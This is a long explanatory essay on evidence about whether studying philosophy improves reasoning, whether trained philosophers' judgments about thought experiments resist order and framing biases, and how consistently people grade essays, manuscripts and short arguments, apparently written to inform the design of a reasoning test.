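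The surveys recorded SAT scores at the start and, for students who graduated between 1994 and 2004, GRE and LSAT scores at the end. Students who graduated from 2010 onwards instead filled in two questionnaires at both the start and the end. On the Habits of Mind scale, they reported how often in the past year they had done things like supporting their opinions with a logical argument or revising their papers. On the Pluralistic Orientation scale, they compared themselves with others their age on traits such as openness to having their views challenged.

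The data showed clear selection. Students whose verbal SAT scores were higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. The same difference in Habits of Mind scores was associated with 34% greater odds, and in Pluralistic Orientation scores with 13% greater odds. Mathematics scores made no significant difference.

Prinzing and Vazquez then adjusted for students' starting results, using SAT scores to adjust the admission test results and first-year answers to adjust the final questionnaire results.

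| Outcome | Philosophy majors | Other majors | Gap in standard deviations | Philosophy's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (out of 800) | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 majors |
| LSAT (out of 180) | 157 | 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | No significant difference | | | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | | | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | | | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The 33-point gap on GRE Verbal equals 0.48 standard deviations only if one standard deviation is about 69 points. Raw GRE Verbal scores in those years had a standard deviation of more than 100, so the 0.48 figure seems to compare the gap with the variation among students who had similar SAT scores. If so, the average philosophy major did better than about 68% of other majors with similar SAT scores. Measured against all test-takers, the same 33 points would be a smaller advantage, around 0.3 standard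 deviations.

### What adjusting for a starting score can and can't do

Suppose that a college gives all its students a reasoning test when they arrive and another when they leave. Future philosophy majors average 60 on the first test and 75 on the second. Other students average 50 and 62. The philosophers finish 13 points ahead, but they also started 10 points ahead. Within each group, students who start 10 points higher tend to finish 8 points higher, so the head start predicts a lead of 8 points. The rest is the adjusted gap:

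adjusted gap = final gap − slope × starting gap = 13 − 0.8 × 10 = 5

This compares philosophy students with other students who started at the same level. It removes the influence of rich parents or a good school, as long as that influence already shows in the first score.

Adjusting for scores at arrival does not remove differences that the first test misses. For example, that test might mainly measure vocabulary, and some students might be better at logic than their vocabulary suggests. If those students tend to choose philosophy, and their extra ability is worth 5 points on the final test, the adjusted gap will be 5 points even if the courses teach nothing. A gap would also appear if philosophy attracted students who would have improved faster in any major.

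Noise in the first test causes another problem. Suppose a 10-point difference in real ability at the start leads to a 10-point difference at the end, and the slope is only 0.8 because luck affects individual first scores. Luck averages out over a large group, so the philosophers' 10-point head start is real and explains 10 points of the final 13-point gap. The courses added only 3 points, and the adjustment overstates their effect by 2.

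A researcher could instead compare how much each group gained. The philosophers gained 15 points and the others 12, and the difference of 3 is the correct answer in the noisy case. But if the first test had no noise, and high scorers really do tend to lose some of their lead over four years, the adjusted figure of 5 would be the better estimate.

The choice of method also affects the real results. In their report for the American Philosophical Association, Prinzing and Vazquez compared gains among the same 122,352 students who filled in the questionnaires. Philosophy majors rose by 0.42 standard deviations on Habits of Mind and other students by 0.30. The difference of 0.12 is half the adjusted gap, so philosophy majors gained more under both methods, but how much more is uncertain. On Pluralistic Orientation, philosophy majors gained no more than other students, so the evidence that philosophy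 makes people more open-minded depends on the method.

Prinzing and Vazquez also estimated each student's probability of majoring in philosophy from SAT scores, sex, race, religion, politics, family income, parents' education and other characteristics, then weighted the students so that philosophy majors and other students were similar in these respects. The results hardly changed, with gaps of about 30 points on GRE Verbal, 2 points on the LSAT and 0.3 standard deviations on each questionnaire. This makes it less likely that family background explains the results, but weighting can't balance characteristics that nobody recorded.

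### Criticisms of the study

One worry from the 2024 review was that only the best philosophy students might take the GRE or LSAT. If so, high SAT scores should predict taking these tests more strongly among philosophy majors than among others. Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign of this stronger link, although philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT. Their check covers only the abilities the SAT measures. Philosophy students who take the LSAT might still be more determined to get into law school, and practise more, than other students with the same SAT scores.

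A commenter on Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers*, a post on a news site for philosophers, observed that if students in some majors had made little effort on the SAT but took the GRE seriously, those majors would appear to have taught them a lot. The GRE Quantitative results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because students who had started trying harder at tests in general should also have improved in mathematics, and philosophy majors did not stand out there. But philosophy majors may have had a growing interest in language and argument that would have raised their verbal scores whatever they studied.

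When another reader passed on a colleague's complaint that the results were only correlations, Prinzing replied that the study had data from the start and end of college, and that philosophy majors still came first on GRE Verbal after the adjustment. That reply addresses the charge that the study merely compared groups at graduation, but not the objection about unmeasured differences, which the paper partly concedes. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so adjusting for SAT scores may not remove all of the advantage on the LSAT that philosophy majors had before college. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest giving students the same reasoning test at the start and end of college, perhaps the California Critical Thinking Skills Test.

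The students also reported their own admission scores. In Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills*, Chris Surprenant, who has surveyed many students, says they often exaggerate their grades. He adds that this would create a false gap only if philosophy students exaggerated more than others, and that there is no particular reason to expect that.

Self-report is a bigger problem for the questionnaires. Philosophy students learn that they ought to support their opinions with arguments and welcome challenges, so after four years they may be more likely to say that they do. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that people describe themselves too favourably, but reply that the test scores, which aren't self-reported, show the same pattern. This is a fair reply, but the test scores and the questionnaires come from students who graduated years apart, so nobody can check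 whether the people who reported better habits also scored higher.

Scores on the questionnaire may also depend on the kind of coursework students do. The largest difference in the 2024 report was in how often students revised papers. By the end of college, philosophy majors did this more often and other students less often. Philosophy majors also kept asking questions in class, while other students asked fewer. But philosophy majors' use of scientific articles grew less than other students' did. A commenter on Daily Nous' *The Benefits of Studying Philosophy* suggested that the scale measures how much demanding writing students do, since philosophy and English majors scored near the top and engineers near the bottom. Students who write more essays have more chances to revise them, whether or not their arguments improve.

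Vazquez and Prinzing disclose in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers* (2025) that the American Philosophical Association paid for their research. The association also owns the journal that published the paper. These ties are a reason to want a replication by other researchers, although the same journal had published the pair's inconclusive review the year before.

### Evidence from experiments

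Random assignment would control for both selection and motivation. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, proposed two designs in the Daily Nous discussion. A university could pay students $1,000 to sign up for an introductory philosophy course, so that twice as many applied as it could take, then admit students by lottery. Or it could offer likely philosophy majors $50,000 to accept a coin toss, with the losers promising never to take another philosophy course. Prinzing and Vazquez doubt that anyone will run a large, long experiment of this kind, but researchers have randomised philosophy lessons for children.

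Philosophy for Children is a programme of classroom discussions about concepts such as truth and fairness, usually prompted by a story or video. Early studies found moderate benefits, with an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations in one review. But most of these studies were small, and several used the New Jersey Test of Reasoning Skills, which its developers had designed around the programme's curriculum. Studies using this test found larger effects than studies using reading and mathematics tests.

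*Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015) reports the first large English trial of the programme of the same name. The trial randomly assigned 22 primary schools to start the programme in 2013 and 26 to wait. After about a year of roughly weekly lessons, pupils in the first group had gained 0.12 standard deviations more in reading and 0.10 more in mathematics than pupils in the second. The evaluators described this as about two extra months of progress. The difference was only 0.07 on a test of general cognitive abilities.

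Those figures depend on comparing gains. Pupils in the programme started 0.16 standard deviations behind the others in reading and were still 0.04 behind at the end. The spread of the gains implies a correlation of about 0.6 between pupils' initial and final reading scores. Since the groups were assigned by lottery, the initial gap would be expected to shrink to about 0.10 even without philosophy lessons. That leaves an effect of about 0.06, half the published one. Schools Week reported that critics also objected to the lack of a statistical significance test. The trial's funder replied that it had rated the findings as only moderately secure.

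The same funder, the Education Endowment Foundation, then paid for a larger trial. Lord, Dirie and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of philosophy for children*, compared 75 schools that offered the programme with 123 that didn't. They found no effect on reading or mathematics, for pupils overall or for those from poor families. Teachers were enthusiastic, and 93% thought their pupils had become better at expressing their views. The pupils' own survey answers showed no improvement in communication, but only two questions covered it, one about explaining ideas and one about working with people who disagree.

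This trial is much stronger evidence than the first, but 35 of the 75 schools weren't running the programme at the expected level after two years. If the programme raised reading scores by 0.06 standard deviations in the other 40 schools and did nothing in these 35, the average effect would be about 0.03, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The trial still makes a large benefit for reading or mathematics unlikely. Neither trial tested whether children became better at philosophical discussion, which the programme was meant to teach, so it may have succeeded at that.

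For college students, most of the evidence comes from comparisons without random assignment. According to the 2024 review, a meta-analysis by Huber and Kuncel found small to moderate gains in critical thinking during college across all majors. To tell whether philosophy adds to these gains, researchers need to compare philosophy students with students in other courses. Claudia Álvarez Ortiz did this in a meta-analysis of 52 studies and found no larger gains from philosophy courses than from others.

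Ortiz found substantially larger gains from argument mapping, in which students draw diagrams showing how the claims in an argument support one another. Simon Cullen and colleagues later compared students in a philosophy course built around argument mapping with students who had wanted to take the course but couldn't get a place. This is a good comparison because both groups were interested in the course. Those who took it improved much more on logic puzzles. Independent judges also gave their final papers higher marks for clarity, structure and understanding of the relevant arguments.

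Other evidence on argument mapping is less encouraging. In a study by Dwyer and colleagues, students who started with weak critical thinking skills improved, while strong students got worse. The technique may hold strong students back, as the review suggests, but chance could produce the same pattern, since people with unusually low or high first scores tend to score closer to the average next time. Students in mapping courses also usually work in groups, where people reason better, so the discussion may help more than the diagrams. Studies that found no benefit may also have gone unpublished.

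### What a gain says about the test

A gain after a philosophy course shows that the test is sensitive to something the course changed. On GRE Verbal, this could be skill with arguments, but several years of difficult reading might have the same effect. The LSAT is closer to the skill in question because most of its questions concern arguments, but adjusting for SAT scores works least well for this test. Farieta and Delprato, cited in a footnote in the 2025 paper, matched Colombian trainee teachers who had studied philosophy with similar trainees who hadn't. Their findings suggest that philosophy improved scores on a test of reconstructing and evaluating the arguments in a text.

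When scores don't rise, the reason is also unclear. The course may not teach the skill, or the test may not measure it or may be too easy to show a gain. When Prinzing and Vazquez analysed data on people with doctorates and professional degrees, philosophers did no better than physicians and lawyers at logic or reflection, because both groups scored close to the maximum. A test this easy can't show whether a doctorate in philosophy improves reasoning.

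Selection matters less for someone who only wants to validate a test. If good reasoners are drawn to philosophy, a sound test should give philosophers higher scores even if their courses taught them nothing. But philosophers also tend to have high verbal ability, so an evaluator making a known-groups comparison would have to match them with people who have similar verbal scores but less practice in argument.

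Cullen and colleagues measured both puzzle scores and the quality of philosophical writing, which suggests a further way to check a test. If the students who improve most on the test also write the best papers afterwards, allowing for how well they wrote before, the test is probably measuring something that matters in philosophy. This check is reliable only if the judges grade the papers well.

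## Whether trained philosophers can set the standard

Experts can set the standard for a test only if their judgment is better than other people's. Academic philosophers are the obvious candidates for a test of philosophical reasoning. A doctorate shows that someone has studied philosophy for years, but not that they judge philosophical questions well. Since about 2010, researchers have directly tested whether philosophers do. Most of these studies use thought experiments, the short imaginary cases that philosophers judge in order to support or attack a theory.

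### The expertise defence

In one well-known case, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting the organs. Most people feel that the surgeon must not do this, and philosophers use that reaction as evidence against theories that would allow it. In the early 2000s, some researchers began to survey ordinary people about such cases, an approach called experimental philosophy. They found that people's reactions sometimes depended on things that can't affect the right answer, such as which of two cases they read first. Some of these researchers concluded that philosophers should stop relying on such reactions.

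Many philosophers answered with the expertise defence, the claim that philosophical training protects philosophers' judgments about cases from the biases found in laypeople. The early surveys had mostly questioned undergraduates, and untrained people's poor intuitions about infinite series don't lead anyone to distrust mathematicians. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defence works only if philosophers' reactions differ from other people's and are also better, meaning less open to irrelevant influences.

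Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, who named the expertise defence, doubted it. They argued in 2010 that people become experts where they get plenty of clear feedback, as chess players and weather forecasters do. In fields without it, such as stockbroking, experience seems to bring little improvement. A philosopher who misjudges a thought experiment may never find out. This makes expertise unlikely but doesn't rule it out, so researchers began giving the same cases to philosophers and to other people.

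### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Some of their cases were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway vehicle from five people onto a track where it kills one. In Push, someone stops the vehicle by shoving a person in front of it. People can reasonably disagree about whether the two acts are equally bad, but their answer shouldn't depend on which case they read first.

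The order of the cases affected philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. When Switch came first, 54% of philosophers rated the two acts the same, and when Push came first, 73% did. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for non-academics. Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics were no less affected, at 50% and 75%. People's reactions to Push are fairly firm, while their reactions to Switch are easier to change, so people who have just condemned Push often condemn Switch too.

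The participants also gave their opinion of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had read Switch before Push, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. An evaluator who made an answer key by majority vote would have got opposite answers from the two groups.

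Three years later, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

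This time the researchers also varied the wording of a choice between two rescue programmes for a disease that will probably kill 800 people. Some participants read that Programme A would save 200 of them, while Programme B had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. The wording had a very large effect across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident. Philosophers chose the gamble 32% of the time when the problem was about people being saved and 79% of the time when it was about people dying. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

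Participants who were forced to wait spent about twice as long on each trolley case, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first one, but order and wording influenced them just as much. About a fifth of the philosophers claimed expertise on trolley problems and double effect, and 40% said they had already had a stable opinion about them, but neither group was less affected than other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. The comparison included only 99 ethicists, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that specialists are less affected.

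The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small difference between philosophers and non-philosophers, so these results are strong evidence against the expertise defence for the cases tested. The finding about principles is less secure because the earlier reversal did not recur in the later study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second.

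The psychologist David Mandel questions whether the wording effect is irrational. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. It would then make sense to prefer the safe programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second. But participants who had already read a problem in one wording split much more evenly on a similar problem in the other wording. If they were only interpreting the words in this way, the earlier problem shouldn't have made much difference.

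Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that people may learn something from one case that rightly changes their view of the next. That could easily happen to a student, but it is less likely for a professor who has known both trolley cases for decades.

An evaluator can deal with part of the problem by giving each wording to half of the experts. On the rescue programmes, this would put support for the gamble at about 56%. That average doesn't favour either wording, but it doesn't describe a settled opinion either, because the majority choice would depend on which version the experts all read.

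### Personality and point of view

Evaluators can't vary the experts' personalities the way they can vary the order of the cases. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, used a validated test to measure how much people knew about the free will debate. Even among people with proven expertise, extraverts were more inclined towards compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do.

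This correlation is less clearly a bias than an order effect is. Extraverts might notice something about responsibility that introverts miss, or the reverse. Still, two panels with equal knowledge but different personalities could produce different answer keys, and testing their knowledge would not show why.

Tobia and colleagues tested whether it matters who performs the act. In a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a visitor to a small town can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Some participants read that the visitor was "you" and others that it was "Jim". The researchers gave this case to 62 philosophers with doctorates and 40 undergraduates. They also gave a version of Switch to 49 philosophers and compared their answers with those of undergraduates in an earlier study.

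| Participants who answered yes | The actor is "you" | The actor is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers: the visitor must shoot | 36% | 9% |
| Undergraduates: the visitor must shoot | 19% | 53% |
| Philosophers: the bystander may use the switch | 89% | 64% |
| Undergraduates: the bystander may use the switch | 65% | 90% |

Philosophers differed from students, as the expertise defence predicts, but they were inconsistent in the opposite direction rather than more consistent. However, the groups were small. About 30 philosophers read each version of the first case, so 9% is only about three people.

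A larger experiment did not replicate the effect. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases at once in a preregistered study (one whose researchers publish their plans before collecting data). They found no reliable effect of point of view in either group and concluded that there probably isn't one.

Tests of the other four biases gave mixed results. In one case, a man could save five swimmers by making a noise that would draw a shark towards him, but the shark would kill a fisherman on the way. Participants rated whether he should make a noise that would result in "the five swimmers being saved" or, in the other version, "the fisherman being killed". The wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. Wording affected both groups on a problem like the choice between rescue programmes. Two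 further biases, one of them the pull of an irrelevant extra option, were significant in both groups only by a more lenient standard.

Horvath and Wiegmann see the shark case as a real advantage for philosophers. But finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Across all five cases, the effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but not significantly so. When Schwitzgebel asked, Wiegmann also acknowledged that the shark result would not survive a correction for the number of biases tested. Philosophers may have a small advantage on some cases, but nobody could have predicted which ones without running the experiment.

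### How students' judgments change

Comparisons between professors and the public don't show when or why their judgments came to differ. In a 2023 study, researchers at the University of Warsaw followed 226 undergraduates who were studying either philosophy or cognitive science. The students judged the same ten thought experiments up to seven times over about three years. The researchers scored each answer by the student's confidence in it, from −5 for a very confident no to +5 for a very confident yes.

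The largest changes came after the first semester, when the philosophy students took a course on the theory of knowledge. The course covered Gettier cases of lucky true belief and a case about a driver who happens to look at the only real barn in an area full of fake ones. Relative to the cognitive science students, the philosophy students' agreement that the person had knowledge fell by 2.26 points on the Gettier case and 1.86 on the barn case. Both changes moved them toward the standard view among philosophers. Their answers changed much less on a third case, which the course did not cover, about a man with a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature.

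If the course had taught a general skill at judging cases about knowledge, the students should have changed their minds about the temperature case too, unless they had a reason not to. The researchers think it more likely that students adopted the verdicts their teachers presented as standard. They found no sign that students with unorthodox reactions were more likely to drop out.

The study is limited because the cognitive science students also took some philosophy, and three years of undergraduate teaching may not be enough to develop expertise. Someone can also learn a real insight about one case without being able to apply it elsewhere. But the results suggest that philosophers can agree about a famous case because they had the same lectures.

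### Where philosophers did better

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a 2010 study of more than 4,000 people, Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers scored higher on it than others with a similar level of education. Training may not be the cause, since Prinzing and Vazquez found high scores among students in their first week of philosophy.

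Nick Byrd later studied how reflection relates to philosophical opinions, in samples that included philosophers and laypeople. People who scored higher on tests of reflection were more likely to prefer atheism to theism, for example. But most links between reflection and opinions disappeared when Byrd controlled for factors such as numeracy, personality and philosophical training. A high score therefore helps little in deciding which philosophers' conclusions to trust.

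Being more reflective also doesn't protect against the biases described above. In *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) cites studies in which irrelevant factors influenced the judgments of more reflective people about cases as much as those of other people. This may be because people can check their first answer on the reflection test by calculation, but can check their first reaction to Switch only against further reactions.

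Philosophers also have advantages that are closer to philosophical work. Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier asked people to identify which details of a thought experiment are relevant to the judgment it is meant to produce. People with doctorates in philosophy did slightly better than laypeople. Guido Löhr found that philosophers answered more consistently than laypeople across different versions of the experience machine, a thought experiment about whether to swap real life for a simulation full of pleasant experiences. But the philosophers were still biased towards whatever the case described as the existing situation.

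Some skills don't lead to better verdicts. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment by Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot on words with several senses. "Jack sees the problems behind him" can mean that Jack knows about the problems, but "sees" also suggests that they are in front of him. Philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at ignoring the irrelevant suggestion, but their judgments were no less affected by the bias that this skill should prevent.

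### Whether the experiments tested expertise

The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the early experiments were a poor test because philosophers can remember their answer to the trolley problem, while laypeople have to work one out. A professor who has taught the case for twenty years formed an opinion long before the experiment, so the order in which the cases are presented shouldn't affect her answer, whether or not philosophers have any special skill. The order did affect philosophers' answers, which still needs explaining.

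Rini considers several explanations. Some participants may not have been real experts, or may have answered carelessly. Others may have had no opinion and picked an answer because the survey required one. In an early PhilPapers survey, a poll of academic philosophers, only 47.9% accepted or rejected using the switch outright, while the rest chose more cautious answers, such as leaning towards one side. Some philosophers may also have had opinions that changed from one occasion to the next. Rini thinks that only this last explanation threatens the expertise defence, and only if the philosophers don't realise that their opinions are unstable, because careful philosophers won't build a theory on a judgment they know is shaky.

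Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw an early version of this criticism and designed their 2015 study partly to answer it. Most of Rini's explanations fit the results badly. The researchers found their contacts on university departments' websites, which makes impostors unlikely, and participants who spent twice as long on the cases were no less affected. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions were affected as much as the rest, so many seem not to have known that their opinions were unstable. In Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment, the best-known problem produced the largest effect, so familiarity didn't make philosophers less susceptible there either.

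In an online exchange about the later study, Rini replied that "stable" is ambiguous in a survey and that few professionals like to call their opinions unstable. This is a reasonable doubt about one question, but it doesn't explain why people who claimed expertise did no better.

Rini proposes a better experiment, in which researchers would question the same philosophers on two occasions, let them answer "no settled view", and ask how confident they are. If only the hesitant answers changed, an evaluator could use the confident ones in an answer key. Jennifer Cole Wright found some evidence for this pattern in laypeople, whose confident judgments were less affected by order than their hesitant ones. The 2015 results make it doubtful that philosophers' confidence is an equally good guide, but the philosophers in that study reported only how stable their views were and how expert they were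 in general, not how confident they were in each answer.

### Expertise in arguments instead of first reactions

Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers might have the same first reactions as everyone else but be better at noticing which ones to distrust and at working out what follows from the others. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen argue that philosophers don't rely on intuitions as evidence. When philosophers describe a case, they also give reasons for their verdict, and other philosophers respond to those reasons. Horvath calls intuitive expertise "largely a myth" but defends this account of what philosophers do.

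If the account is right, the experiments measured something that has little to do with philosophers' real skill. Some direct evidence for such a skill comes from a 1991 study, cited by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found philosophy graduate students much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Kuhn's study tested something closer to what a grader of arguments does than any of the bias experiments did. But it is an old study of students, and it doesn't show how much of their skill came from training.

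One possible objection is that the instruction to consider arguments on both sides did nothing to reduce the biases, but a minute or two of private thought is very different from writing an argument down and having colleagues attack it. The order effect on philosophers' views about double effect in the 2012 study is more worrying. They apparently adjusted the principle to fit the verdicts they had just given, so their skill at making views consistent may have spread the effect of an arbitrary order from their verdicts to the principle. The 2015 study didn't reproduce that result, but it found a similar one. Among philosophers who had read about pulling a lever that drops someone in front of the vehicle, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming someone impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing the person. Non-philosophers showed no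 clear difference.

How much these biases threaten a test of argument depends on what the arguments appeal to. A grader whose reaction to Switch depends on what came before it may also rate a trolley-based critique of utilitarianism differently from one day to the next. A critique based on infinite sums is less vulnerable to this. Evaluators could measure the problem by giving graders the same critique in different wordings, or after different cases. The bias experiments asked people for verdicts on cases and principles, so they don't measure how much the biases would affect grades for arguments.

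### What follows from disagreement

Even experts with stable opinions could not supply an answer key if they disagreed with each other. Suppose a question has two possible answers, exactly one of which is true, and philosophers split 60 to 40 between them. Whichever answer is true, at least 40% of the philosophers are wrong.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers put 100 questions to academic philosophers, and 1,785 took part. 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The others gave different answers, such as that the question was unclear. So at most about 70% of those who took a side are right (62/88), and only about 30% are if anti-realism is true. On whether the mind is entirely physical, 52% favoured physicalism and 32% opposed it, so at most about 62% of those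 who took a side are right (52/84).

Some of this disagreement may be verbal. If two philosophers mean different things by "physical", both may be right. But the answer key would still be flawed, because a test-taker could lose marks for using a word differently from the majority.

There is a better case for trusting the majority as a group. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. By this reasoning, a 60 to 40 split could be strong evidence for the more popular answer, even though no single philosopher is very reliable.

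However, a group whose members each have a 40% chance of being right would split in the same proportions, with most of them wrong, so we can't tell from the split which kind of group it is. Philosophers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since they read the same books and, as the Warsaw results suggest, may learn some of their verdicts from their teachers. Choosing only specialists creates another problem, because people's opinions affect what they specialise in. For example, someone who already believes in God has more reason to take up the philosophy of religion, so specialists in that subject may agree for reasons unrelated to their arguments.

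An answer key based on expert conclusions is therefore likely to penalise some people and AI systems for being right. It would also give full marks to a system that had memorised the survey. But philosophers who reach different conclusions may still be good judges of arguments, because their conclusions depend on more than the argument they are judging. Suppose two philosophers agree that an argument triples the odds of physicalism. One started with even odds and ends at 3 to 1 in favour, a probability of 75%. The other started at 6 to 1 against and ends at 2 to 1 against, a probability of about 33%. They would answer the survey differently, although they gave the argument the same weight.

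## How far people agree when they grade arguments

Two philosophers can reach opposite conclusions and still give an argument the same weight. Researchers have measured how often graders agree in practice. Little of this research concerns philosophy, but it covers student essays, journal manuscripts, short arguments about public issues, and debates. Someone building a test of conceptual reasoning can use these figures to estimate roughly how much agreement to expect.

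### Student essays

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, an early study by the testing organisation ETS, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students, without telling the readers what to look for. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they could choose among nine grades.

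The median correlation between two readers' grades was low, at 0.31. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The correlation is a better guide to agreement than this spread, because a few eccentric readers out of 53 are enough to fill most of the scale.

Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in grades came from chance and the tastes of individual readers. The readers shared a view of which papers were better, but fell into five "schools of thought" with different standards. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so sharing a profession didn't make them agree. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), Torgerson and Green had found three weak groupings among 20 readers of 38 essays, but thought these might be due to chance. Diederich's larger study is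 better evidence that such schools exist.

Modern markers who grade specific aspects of an essay can agree much more closely. For *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), two people marked 120 school essays. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.77 for relevance to 0.95. Alpha is related to Cohen's kappa, but it can handle more than two raters and give small disagreements less weight than large ones. The shared criteria probably explain part of the higher agreement, but two people on one research project also have more in common than 53 people from six professions. It is also easier to agree on whether an essay keeps to its subject than on how good it is overall.

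### Journal referees

Journal referees, like people grading philosophy, judge whether an author's reasons support the conclusions. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, meaning about a third of the variation in referees' ratings reflected differences between manuscripts and the rest came from disagreement between referees. In studies that used Cohen's kappa, the mean was 0.17. If two referees would agree on half of the manuscripts by chance, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5% of them.

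Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, so some of the high figures may be due to chance in small samples. However, the mean of 0.34 is slightly too low, because nine of the 44 coefficients were ordinary correlations between referees, which Bornmann and colleagues in effect squared before averaging.

The studies were sorted into four groups: economics and law, natural sciences, medicine, and social sciences. Philosophy isn't one of them, and it is hard to guess how much its referees would agree. They usually have no data to check, so more depends on their opinion of the argument, but they also have more training in evaluating arguments.

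Some disagreement among referees may have causes other than poor judgment. An editor may deliberately choose one referee who knows the statistics and another who knows the subject. Referees also consider whether a paper is original and suits the journal. If editors have already rejected the worst submissions, the remaining papers will be more similar in quality and harder to rank. A test builder can avoid some of these problems by asking graders a narrower question and including work that varies widely in quality.

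### How much it helps to add graders

When single graders are unreliable, a test builder can average the scores of several. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Ennis used to predict the reliability of longer tests, also predicts the reliability of this average. The formula is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders. If r is 0.35, close to the figures for essay readers in 1961 and for journal referees, four graders give a reliability of (4 × 0.35)/(1 + 3 × 0.35), or about 0.68, and eight give about 0.81.

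| Raters | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of their average | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The first few extra raters help most, and it takes nine more to get from 0.81 to 0.90. Large examinations usually can't use that many. According to *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test* (1964), 145 readers had about a week to grade some 80,000 essays, and each candidate's score was the sum of just two readings.

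The formula also shows why it matters whether a published figure describes one rater or the average of a group. The readers in the 1961 study had a median correlation of 0.31, but the average of all 53 would have a reliability of about 0.96. A second panel of similar readers would therefore put the papers in almost the same order, even though any two readers often disagreed. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.996 for the average of nine people who rated 300 answers written by language models. Single raters in that study also agreed almost perfectly, with a mean correlation of 0.967. People can evidently grade some kinds of text very consistently, so the low figures for arguments are not typical of all grading.

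### Crowds rating short arguments

IBM researchers collected many ratings of arguments while working on Speech by Crowd, a service that gathers arguments from large audiences. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) used 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words on subjects such as gambling and vegetarianism. For each argument, they asked 15 to 17 online workers whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech, regardless of their own opinion. Workers also chose the better of two arguments for the same side. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked the recommendation question about 30,497 arguments, with ten workers answering for each. Workers in both studies also said which side each argument was on.

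| Mean kappa between workers | Toledo and colleagues | Gretz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which side is the argument on? | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Would you recommend it? | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Which of two arguments is better? | 0.42 | – |

Agreement about quality was barely above chance. Carelessness can't explain most of this, because the workers did agree about which side an argument was on, and people clicking at random wouldn't. The researchers had removed workers who often got the side wrong, which weakens this evidence a little, but the gap between the first two rows is very large.

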